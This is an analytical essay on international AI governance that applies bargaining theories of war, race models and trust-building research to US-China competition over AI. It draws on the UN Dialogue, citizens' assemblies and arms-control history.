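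Some campaigners behaved much like Young's activist. Days before the Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency and its partners announced an AI for Good Global Commission of heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, with no seats for civil society. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports an open letter of protest and a rival "Not AI for Good" summit organised by the campaign group Access Now. The commission has no regulatory power either, but its membership suggests whom the agency thought it needed to persuade.

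The UN process did produce some practical work. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a capacity-building network, and Secretary-General António Guterres said he would soon propose a global fund for AI. EJIL: Talk! describes access to technology as the theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. That fits the Spanish findings, because helping poorer countries use AI costs money but doesn't require any leading developer to slow down or admit inspectors.

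The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly may decide at that review whether the Dialogue continues.

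Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the difficulty to including everyone, which makes the Dialogue legitimate but tends to reduce the result to what the least willing government will accept.

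### When recommendations get a response

Governments seem more likely to act if they have promised a specific response beforehand. When Ireland set up a Constitutional Convention in 2012, its government promised to answer each report in parliament within four months. Several answers were late, and only a few recommendations went to a referendum, including one on same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015 by 62% to 38%. Macron's promise was bolder but vaguer. He set no deadline and did not say how to judge whether a weakened proposal still counted as unfiltered.

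Legal requirements make it harder for governments to refuse recommendations, even when the requirements are modest. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a 2019 law created a permanent citizens' council. Parliament can reject the recommendations of the assemblies the council convenes, but it must debate them and explain any rejection. A law can also give the decision to voters, though whoever writes the rules still sets the terms. In 2005, British Columbia held a referendum, as its government had promised, on the voting system that its citizens' assembly had designed. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

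Politicians also hesitate to reject a recommendation if the public can punish them for it. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended a much more liberal abortion law than most politicians had been willing to defend. A parliamentary committee took up most of its recommendations, and a year later 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. By then, refusing to hold the vote would probably have hurt the government more than holding it.

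These cases don't prove that promises and laws cause governments to act. A government that makes a firm promise may already want to do what it expects the assembly to recommend, and may convene the assembly mainly for political cover. Taiwan's law against scam advertisements passed quickly partly because the ministry that organised the assembly wanted such a law. The fairest test would be a recommendation that the sponsor disliked but had committed to answer. France comes closest, since Macron disliked some of the recommendations. The promise there led to a detailed response but much less action.

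An AI company could already meet the first condition by promising to publish a reasoned reply to every recommendation within, say, 60 days, and listing in advance the grounds on which it might refuse. The other two are harder to meet. A company's board can usually withdraw a promise that no law enforces, and most of the people affected by its models can't vote its directors out. Customers can switch chatbots, but few will do so over a consultation they never heard of. The company's researchers may have more influence because they are hard to replace, but they are a small and unrepresentative group.

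The Dialogue did not meet any of these conditions in 2026. Governments had promised only to attend, and probably few voters anywhere noticed what their delegation said. The "common understandings" of 2027 could make refusal slightly harder, because a government that broke one would be contradicting a text it had helped to write. But governments know this, and they are likely to accept weaker wording the more they expect others to hold them to it.

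## Why rational rivals sometimes fight instead of settling

Governments that want different things often settle for weak wording, as they did in Geneva. It is harder to explain why they sometimes miss a deal that would leave them all better off. War is the clearest case, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that understand this would ever go to war.

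### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A *a* and B *b*. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both states prefer peace if A's share is between those two figures. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war.

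If the states are equally strong (*p* = 0.5) and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. A can demand more when it is stronger, but the range is just as wide, so an imbalance of power doesn't by itself give either side a reason to fight.

One familiar explanation of war is that no world government exists to prevent it. Fearon agrees that this matters, but it doesn't explain why two states would choose a destructive war over a settlement. Another is that each side expected to gain more from the war than it would lose. That can be true of both sides even when some peaceful split would have served both better. So it isn't enough to say that the United States and China will clash over AI because their interests conflict and nobody can restrain them.

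Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be one true probability that a given state would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half, and Fearon thinks few leaders have had that preference, with Hitler as a possible exception. The states must also be able to divide whatever they are disputing. Under these conditions, he argues, rational states fight only if they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Indivisible stakes could in principle be a third cause of war.

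### Private information and reasons to bluff

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what they are dividing, A will refuse any share below 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.5. No deal is possible because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the total damage of 0.2.

Rival governments could try comparing evidence. Two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as how well a new weapon works. That government could say what it knows, but weak states also gain from seeming strong, so its rival may not believe the claim.

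For example, B may suspect that A has a secret military AI system. Without the system, A would win a war half the time and would accept a share of 0.4. With it, A would win 70% of the time and would accept nothing below 0.6. B thinks there is a 30% chance that the system exists. If B offers 0.6, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.4. If B offers only 0.4, there is a 70% chance that A accepts and B keeps 0.6, and a 30% chance of a war worth 0.2 to B. The lower offer is worth 0.48 to B on average, so B makes it and takes a 30% risk of war.

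If A has the system, it would like to say so and avoid the war. But it would make the same claim if it didn't, because being believed would raise its share from 0.4 to 0.6, so B learns nothing from the claim. A could demonstrate the system, though that might show B how to copy it or defend against it. Sincere talk can't solve this problem unless A backs it with evidence that a bluffing state would find hard to produce.

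Talk is more useful when governments disagree because the question is complicated and neither has a reason to mislead the other. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning. They are probably common with AI, because even experts on the same side disagree about what a model can do. American and Chinese scientists could correct some honest mistakes by comparing how they test models, although they might withhold whatever their governments considered useful in a war.

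Military AI is also harder to assess than most weapons. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's model to study a possible war between AI systems and humanity. Goldstein points out there that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure, and that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. Both points also apply to rivalry between states. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but it can't show how good the AI model running in the data centre is at finding flaws in a rival's networks. Even the government that owns the model may not know until it uses it.

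Fearon's model identifies what makes war more likely but often can't predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example above, B makes the same low offer whether or not the secret system exists, and war follows only if the system exists. Someone who knew everything B knew could have put the risk of war at 30%, but couldn't have predicted whether it would happen.

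### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over who it should be. Similarly, only one country can be the first to build superintelligence.

Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three causes. Most disputes between states involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can receive money or concessions on another in return. For example, the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska. Two princes claiming the same throne could even have taken turns as king, although that would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody suggested it. When states treat a dispute as indivisible, Fearon thinks the cause is usually domestic politics or something else outside the issue itself. Two countries competing to build superintelligence could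 share control of a single project, divide its income, or agree that neither will build it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are never a separate cause of war. Suppose two equally strong states toss a coin for a territory worth 1 to each of them. Each would get 0.5 on average, against 0.4 from a war with the same odds. But the loser would have nothing, and could still start a war worth 0.4 on average. An agreement better than war exists, but neither state can rely on the other to accept the result. Sincere talk can help rivals find a way to divide or exchange what they want, but it can't make the loser keep the bargain.

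### When a promise stops being worth keeping

Powell concludes that rational states fight either because of private information or because of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have a reason to break it. A commitment problem can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other.

Suppose A and B share a prize of 1 in each of five periods. A war settles the shares for good and reduces each side's total by 0.2. Each side currently has a 0.5 chance of winning, so fighting now gives B an average of 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.3.

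Both governments know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 in the second period and stay there. To prevent a war now, A can offer B the whole first prize, and it would like to promise B a generous share of the remaining four. But once A is strong, it could get 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.4 by fighting, and it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 0.6 for B. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.6 to B, so B attacks before A grows stronger.

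| A's chance of winning from the second period | What A could then get by fighting | The most B can get in peace | What B gets by fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | Peace is possible |
| 0.725 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Tipping point |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | War |

In the table, a strong A demands only what it could get by fighting. A might instead push B down to what *B* could get by fighting, which is 0.2 if A's chance is 0.9. Peace would then be worth at most 1.2 to B, or 2.4 if A's chance rose only to 0.6. War would still follow only in the first case, but the tipping point would fall from 0.725 to 0.625. A smaller shift is therefore enough to cause war if B expects A to bargain harder later.

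Powell derives the general rule that peace breaks down when the amount the rising state can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than a war would waste. In the example, A could secure 2.3 by fighting now and 3.4 by fighting in the next period, an increase of 1.1, while the war would waste only 0.4.

Neither side has lied or misunderstood anything. A may sincerely intend to be generous, but B has to consider what A will want when it no longer needs B's consent. Talk alone can't solve this problem, and can only help the two governments find an arrangement that changes what A could gain later by breaking its promise or keeps A from becoming so strong so quickly.

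Powell thinks it is strange to explain the Second World War by private information, because this implies that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted. Britain did make concessions while it was unsure of his aims, but it became less willing as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of "accommodating him". Powell also mentions that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters usually understood each other's strength quite well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they went on. Honesty between rivals can make war less likely, but a government can also learn from it that it would rather fight its rival than satisfy it.

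Commitment problems can also arise when striking first is an advantage. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning it and loses 0.1 in the war. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to either state, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Both would still prefer a peaceful split to a war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Cyberweapons that could disable a rival's forces without warning might create this situation.

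A concession can also make the next one harder to refuse. Fearon and Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, which give military power to whoever holds them. Advanced chips are similar. If the United States sold them to China in return for a limit on military AI, the chips could strengthen China's position in later negotiations, so an American official who sincerely wanted the limit could still reject the deal.

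### How fast AI shifts power

The speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 0.1 each period, from 0.5 to 0.9. In the second period A's chance is 0.6, so it could get 2.2 by fighting, and B can again expect up to 2.8 in peace. Powell's rule is satisfied in every later period too. A ends up just as strong as in the example that led to war, but B always has enough to gain from another period of peace.

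AI may not allow such a gradual adjustment. Diplomats rarely finish a treaty in months, which is all the time they would have in the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner expects. If he is right, a slowdown would let rivals renegotiate as their relative power changes, as well as leaving more time for safety research. Amodei's waiting period might help a little with this, but it would have to slow the leader without letting a rival jump ahead, since a rival's sudden lead would create the same problem with the roles reversed.

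A more damaging war is easier to avoid. In the example, if war did more than 0.55 of damage to each side instead of 0.2, B would prefer peace even if A's chance of winning were about to jump to 0.9. Nuclear weapons would make a full-scale war between the United States and China far more damaging than the wars that most of this theory describes, which is a good reason to expect both governments to tolerate a large shift in power. A cyberattack on a data centre does much less damage, which is why Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on sabotage for most of its threats. But sabotage only delays A's rise, and B may have to repeat it a year later against better defences.

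### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if the United States seemed likely to develop powerful AI well before anyone else, other governments might fear "trampling", meaning that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their country's survival. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a government that expected this might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

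It is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. The United States would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, which depends on several demanding technical conditions. For instance, a country that could find all but two of a rival's nuclear submarines might still lose many of its own cities. If AI can't solve that problem, it would shift power much less than a decisive advantage implies.

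However, a government acts on what it believes, so it may attack to prevent an advantage that was never possible. It may also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as part of American state power. An American company's statement that it has no military plans might therefore do little to reassure Beijing.

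Patell and Guest think it is very hard to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A promise made now may mean little once the United States is far more powerful, and its leaders and their aims may have changed by then. But they think real governments will be less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample them. They may also expect to catch up.

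The five-period example shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Suppose A and B are equally strong and share every prize equally, so peace is worth 2.5 to B. B fears that A may gain a decisive advantage in the second period and take everything from then on, in which case B would lose 2. Fighting now is worth 2.3 to B, so it will wait only if it puts the chance of this at 10% or less.

B might think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A gets one if so, and a 60% chance that A would then trample it. The combined chance is 15%, so B attacks. If A can lower B's 60% estimate to 30%, the combined chance falls to 7.5% and B waits, even though it still doesn't trust A much. If each side lost 1 from war instead of 0.2, B would wait unless it thought trampling more likely than not. B's threshold for attacking would be lower if it thought losing its independence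 was worse than losing every prize.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the work they cite, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The bargaining model can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't supply the probabilities, but it does show that the likelihood of war depends on how much the other government would lose by attacking, as well as on how frightened it is.

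### RAND's model of the race

Most governments that feared falling behind in AI would probably speed up their own work before considering an attack. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that choice for RAND, an American research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

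In the model, two identical countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less on safety. Exactly one of them will build it and receive a payoff *F*, while the other receives a smaller payoff *S*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

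A country that accelerates while the other is cautious raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*). The result depends on whether that gain is larger than *c*. If *F* is 10, *S* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 7.8 for that country, 4.2 for the other | 5.8 for that country, 2.2 for the other |
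| Both accelerate | 6 each | 4 each |

If the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 6 each instead of 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, each country prefers caution when it expects its rival to be cautious, and acceleration when it expects its rival to accelerate. This is a coordination game like the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe.

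Honest argument can therefore do more in RAND's model than in Powell's. If scientists persuaded both governments that the shared cost was 3 rather than 1, mutual caution would become stable, provided each government had some way of knowing that the other was being cautious. If they persuaded only one government, it would still accelerate.

The result depends partly on the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits, that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer added danger, holding back might be better, but in this example the extra cost would have to be more than 1.8.

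In another version, the countries invest over many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Abraham and colleagues find that caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the countries care more about what they earn in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If mutual caution earns a country 0.2 more per round than racing ahead alone would, caution is stable only while the chance of AGI in each round is below 20%.

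Caution may not earn more, since companies with better models usually attract more customers. But the countries may still be able to sustain caution if each threatens to accelerate permanently once a rival speeds up. This threat weakens as AGI approaches, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out. Countries that want to agree on restraint therefore have a reason to do so early.

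### When the country behind takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two countries that may be at different stages. Their knowledge improves by chance over time. In each period, a country can wait, use a less powerful version of the technology that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both countries.

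A disaster is worth −1 to each country, victory is worth 0, and defeat is worth −*e*. Stafford and colleagues call *e* "enmity", because it measures how bad it is to lose to this particular rival. They assume *e* is below 1, so each country would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

They find that greater enmity never makes the race safer, and that it is most dangerous when the country behind is capable enough to win by cutting corners. Suppose that country has a 90% chance of losing if it waits. If it uses an unsafe system now, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of losing and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the level of enmity, *e*, is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.72 and gambling is worth −0.44, so it gambles. If *e* is 0.2, waiting is worth −0.18 and gambling is worth −0.26, so it waits.

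A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the country behind is fairly capable. The country behind can get the same performance from a version it understands better if it catches up. An unequal race is safer when enmity is moderate, or when the country behind has almost no chance even if it cuts corners.

These results complicate Anthropic's argument for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a lead is safest if China either gives up or doesn't much mind losing. A lead that left China frightened but still able to compete could be more dangerous than a tie. Nobody knows which of these situations a 12-month lead would produce, since the result depends on how badly China wants to avoid losing as well as on the length of the lead.

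Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race riskier. Suppose countries refuse to use their most powerful version while it has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, and use a weaker version with a 5% chance instead. If engineers reduce the 25% to 15%, the countries may switch to the powerful version, which would raise the chance of disaster in each attempt from 5% to 15%. For one set of numbers with low enmity, they find that countries make this switch as the powerful version's risk falls from about 20% to 17%. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because the countries are already using the powerful version. This suggests that a small improvement may need an agreement on restraint to go with it, but it is not a general argument against safety research.

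The model has important limits. It assumes that each country knows exactly how advanced the other is, which is unlikely with military AI. Stafford and colleagues also focus on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, although real governments may fall into a more dangerous one. If a government thinks defeat is as bad as a shared disaster, as the Lowy Institute writer fears, the model's assumptions don't hold.

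### Leaders, domestic politics and accidents

All these models treat a country as a single rational decision-maker, but real leaders may believe their own propaganda. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon discusses, thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and he traced much of that disagreement to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon sets irrational causes aside because he wants to know whether rational ones are enough to explain war. Deliberation could be more useful against the irrational causes. A cabinet whose members all expect to win resembles Sunstein's like-minded groups, and one well-informed dissenter might do more good there than in a dispute between two governments that already understand each other.

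Leaders also don't bear the full cost of a war. If two countries are equally strong and war would cost each 0.1, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, but if each leader feels only a tenth of his country's cost, the range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51. If war would also help both leaders stay in office, the range may disappear. Fearon excludes such cases from his analysis, although he believes they are very important in practice. Powell adds that a shift in power between domestic factions can lead to a foreign war that a united country would have avoided.

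The same problem affects the AI race, where companies make many of the decisions. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to be cautious has no reason to accelerate. But an executive who would get the whole gain from being first and bear only a third of that cost would face the prisoner's dilemma again. This supports letting people outside the companies share in the decision, because they would bear the rest of the cost.

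Powell shows that a state may also go to war to escape the permanent burden of keeping up with a rival. In the five-period example, B gets 2.5 if it shares the prizes equally with A. If B has to spend 0.1 in every period to keep up with A, peace is worth only 2.0, less than the 2.3 it would get by fighting now. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare in a research race, because a country can't easily turn most of its economy over to research.

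The models of war and the models of the race also leave out different dangers. In the RAND paper and in Stafford and colleagues' model, countries can speed up or cut corners but can't attack each other's laboratories. Fearon and Powell allow attacks, but they don't include a technology that might escape its owner's control. A real government could face both dangers at once. China might attack an American project because it feared an accident there, even if it believed that the United States would never try to dominate it. A promise of restraint would not remove that fear, and American officials would also have to show that the system was safe.

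## How to tell sincere negotiation from stalling, and what makes a promise hold

A government will probably begin by offering to talk if it wants to reassure a rival about its AI projects, but it may make the same offer in the same words if it wants to keep racing while the rival waits.

### Reasons to talk without wanting a deal

In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the strategist Fred Iklé used the term "side effects" for what a government gains from negotiations besides an agreement. It may gain time, or collect intelligence from the other side's questions and offers, which reveal what that side fears. It may also make propaganda by appearing reasonable to allies and voters.

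In *Words of War* (2025), his theory of wartime diplomacy, Eric Min calls talks insincere when at least one side wants them mainly for their side effects. He concentrates on two of these, gaining time to rearm and shifting blame. In late 1948, for example, Israel was winning the war but helped draft a Security Council resolution that called for a negotiated peace and a return to earlier lines. It expected the Arab states to refuse. When they did, they drew the criticism while Israel kept advancing.

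The same governments can be sincere in one round of talks and insincere in another. In July 1919 Polish and Soviet envoys met during their war and failed to agree, but both wanted to meet again in secret, which suggests they were looking for a compromise. When they met in Minsk in August 1920, the battle for Warsaw was under way and each side wanted to see who would win, so each made demands it expected the other to reject. They signed a peace protocol that October, after Poland had won the battle.

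Stalling helps only a party that gains from delay. If the United States and China kept training models while they negotiated, delay would suit whichever expected to finish first. If they froze training during the talks, delay would suit a country that could use the time to catch up on chips or research. Either country could test the other by proposing a short freeze that ends on a fixed date unless the talks make progress. A country that wanted a deal would lose little by accepting, while one that wanted open-ended delay would have less reason to keep talking.

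### When wartime talks end wars

In *Words of War*, Min examines 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only 49 of the 189 rounds of talks in those wars led directly to peace. Talks took place on 17% of the days of war, largely because governments feared that an offer to talk would look like weakness. When Fidel Castro proposed negotiations in a private message to Lyndon Johnson in 1964, he added that Johnson should not mistake it for a sign of weakness.

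Before 1945, warring states rarely negotiated. Talks became more common once one side was clearly winning, and they then usually ended the war quickly. Russia and Japan first negotiated when 95% of their war of 1904–05 was over, and they agreed on terms within weeks. Since 1945, outside governments and the United Nations have pushed warring states to negotiate much sooner. Talks have become more frequent and now happen largely regardless of how the fighting is going, although they are still more likely to succeed when one side has a solid advantage.

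The Falklands War of 1982 is Min's main example of the newer pattern. Mediation began within days, and two failed rounds took up more than half of the war. Britain used the time to bring its forces across the Atlantic. *Words of War* recounts that Margaret Thatcher also worried about Argentine stalling, and told an interviewer that endless talks would make it harder for Britain to use force.

According to *Words of War*, talks that the warring states arranged themselves ended the war about a third of the time, compared with about one time in seven for talks that outsiders arranged. The number of battles fell by 43% during the states' own talks and by only 6% during talks that outsiders arranged.

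In the 60 days after talks failed, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked, and the results came closer to what the two sides' resources would have predicted. Most of this effect followed the first failed round. Min tested random dates and found no similar shift, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain it. But the shift doesn't prove that anyone was stalling, because a state that negotiated sincerely would also use a lull to mobilise. The year 1945 is also a crude measure of outside pressure, since nuclear weapons arrived in the same year.

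McInerny (2025) reports in *Negotiation as a tool of war* that Min advises outside powers to help the two sides communicate and stand ready to mediate, instead of continually demanding talks. They could also make a settlement safer or the war more expensive. If Min's theory applies to AI, then as public pressure for talks grows, a government's willingness to attend them would be weaker evidence that it wants an agreement.

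### What the law requires

Some legal systems define bad faith by conduct that a court can check without knowing what anyone intended. American labour law, as Min describes it, forbids employers and unions from avoiding meetings, withholding relevant information, creating deadlocks over irrelevant topics or refusing to sign a completed agreement.

International law has vaguer tests for sincere negotiation. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), its judgment in a case Bolivia brought against Chile, the International Court of Justice explained that states are normally free to negotiate or not. States that have accepted a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful, so they cannot insist on their own position "without contemplating any modification", and they must pay reasonable regard to the other side's interests. But the court repeated the general rule that "an obligation to negotiate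 does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement".

Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, argued that decades of talks and declarations obliged Chile to negotiate over access to the sea. The International Court of Justice found that Chile had never taken on a legal obligation to do so, and therefore did not have to judge whether Chile had negotiated in good faith. Holding talks doesn't create a duty to continue them unless the terms and circumstances show that the parties meant to be legally bound. A joint statement by two governments that merely welcomes a "dialogue" on AI would therefore probably not oblige them to negotiate.

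Judging Chile's good faith would have been difficult anyway. In 1975 it offered Bolivia a strip of coast in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian territory. An earlier agreement required Peru's consent, and Peru made a counter-proposal that neither Chile nor Bolivia accepted. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, Bolivia broke off relations in 1978, complaining that Chile was inflexible and had not tried hard enough to persuade Peru. Chile's detailed offer suggests that it was sincere, but a state that wanted to stall might also make an offer that depended on another state's consent.

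Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) creates a stronger duty by committing every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. In a nonbinding 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted this as an obligation to achieve a precise result, and the judges agreed unanimously that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion. The United States and Russia have made large cuts since the Cold War, but the nuclear powers have never negotiated complete disarmament. The Marshall Islands sued several of them in 2014, but in 2016 the court declined to hear the cases because it found no legal dispute between the parties. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give critics a commitment to cite, but a government that meant to stall could probably sign it without much risk.

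### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. In each pair of numbers, the first is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this assurance game, or stag hunt, each country wants joint restraint but doesn't want to hold back alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is two thirds or more. If *p* is one half, restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so A races even though it would prefer a deal.

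A's doubts are reasonable because B may have different payoffs. If an insincere rival gets 5, instead of 3, from racing while A holds back, it will race whatever it expects A to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) similarly defines trust as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting your cooperation.

A can learn about B's sincerity from what B does. Suppose half of 100 possible rivals are sincere, and 90% of the sincere ones and 30% of the insincere ones would take a certain step. Then 45 of the 60 rivals that take the step are sincere, so seeing B take it raises the probability that B is sincere from 50% to 75%. If A expects a sincere rival to hold back, restraint is now worth 3 to A and racing 2.75. If B refuses to take the step, the probability falls to 5/40, or 12.5%. A statement that every rival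 would make leaves it at 50%.

The starting point matters as much as the act:

| Sincere rivals who would act | Insincere rivals who would act | Probability of sincerity, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 43% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 69% |

A government that starts out very suspicious needs an act that hardly any insincere rival would take, or several weaker ones.

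B also has to trust A. Suppose A is 75% sure that B is sincere, but thinks there is only an 80% chance that a sincere B trusts A enough to hold back. A then sees a 60% chance that B will hold back, so A races. Each government needs evidence that the other is sincere, and needs to know that the other has received such evidence too.

### Acts that only a sincere rival would choose

A country's willingness to make a sacrifice is not necessarily good evidence that it is sincere. Suppose countries A and B would otherwise race and each get a payoff of 2. If B persuades A to hold back, B gains 2 more if it is sincere and 3 more if it is not. Either type of B would give up 1 to persuade A, but only an insincere B would give up 2.5. To be convincing, a gesture has to require a larger sacrifice from an insincere B than from a sincere one.

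Admitting inspectors could distinguish a sincere country from an insincere one. A sincere country might lose some commercial secrets, a loss of 1, while an insincere one would also lose its hidden project, a loss of 4. After counting the benefits of admitting inspectors, the sincere country would gain 1 and the insincere one would lose 1.

Kydd argues that governments can build trust through gestures large enough that an insincere government would not make them, but small enough that a sincere one would take the risk. He explains the end of the Cold War partly this way. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade the West would have been much less willing to give up those forces.

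A company's brief pause is weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would have set the company back little if it had also needed the time for other reasons, and a company that intended to race later could have accepted the same delay. A longer pause would be more convincing but also more dangerous for a sincere company whose competitors kept going.

Verification can reduce the trust that a government needs. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a racing rival early enough for A to start racing too. Catching the rival after the race is over doesn't help. Early detection would give A 2 instead of 0, so restraint would be worth 4*p* + 2*q*(1 − *p*). If *q* is 50%, A needs only a 50% chance that B will hold back, down from 67%. If *q* is 80%, about 29% is enough.

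### Four attempts at arms control

Four earlier attempts to control weapons differed greatly in what rivals could check.

| Attempt | What rivals could check | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very little in the Soviet Union without inspectors | The Soviet Union built its own bomb | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The number of battleships, though their exact size was harder to measure | Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet | Countries largely respected the limits on battleships until the treaty ended in 1936 |
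| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost nothing, because it had no inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | A massive violation that went on for about two decades |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Missiles, bases and factories, with inspections until 2001 | Gorbachev accepted inspections and unequal cuts. Russia later developed a disputed missile | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the treaty ended in 2019 |

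Under the **Baruch Plan**, an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials from the mine onwards, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. This was a commitment problem, because each side wanted to depend as little as possible on what the other would do later. Neither government's conduct was reassuring, since the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own. Historians still disagree about whether either side expected to reach an agreement.

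The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington naval conference by offering to scrap 30 large warships, 15 of them still under construction. He was giving up less than it seemed, because Congress might not have paid to finish the 15. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, and learned that it would settle for a fleet 60% as large as the American one. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build, in shipyards that foreign attachés can watch. Competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan had to give two years' notice when it decided to leave, so the other countries had some warning.

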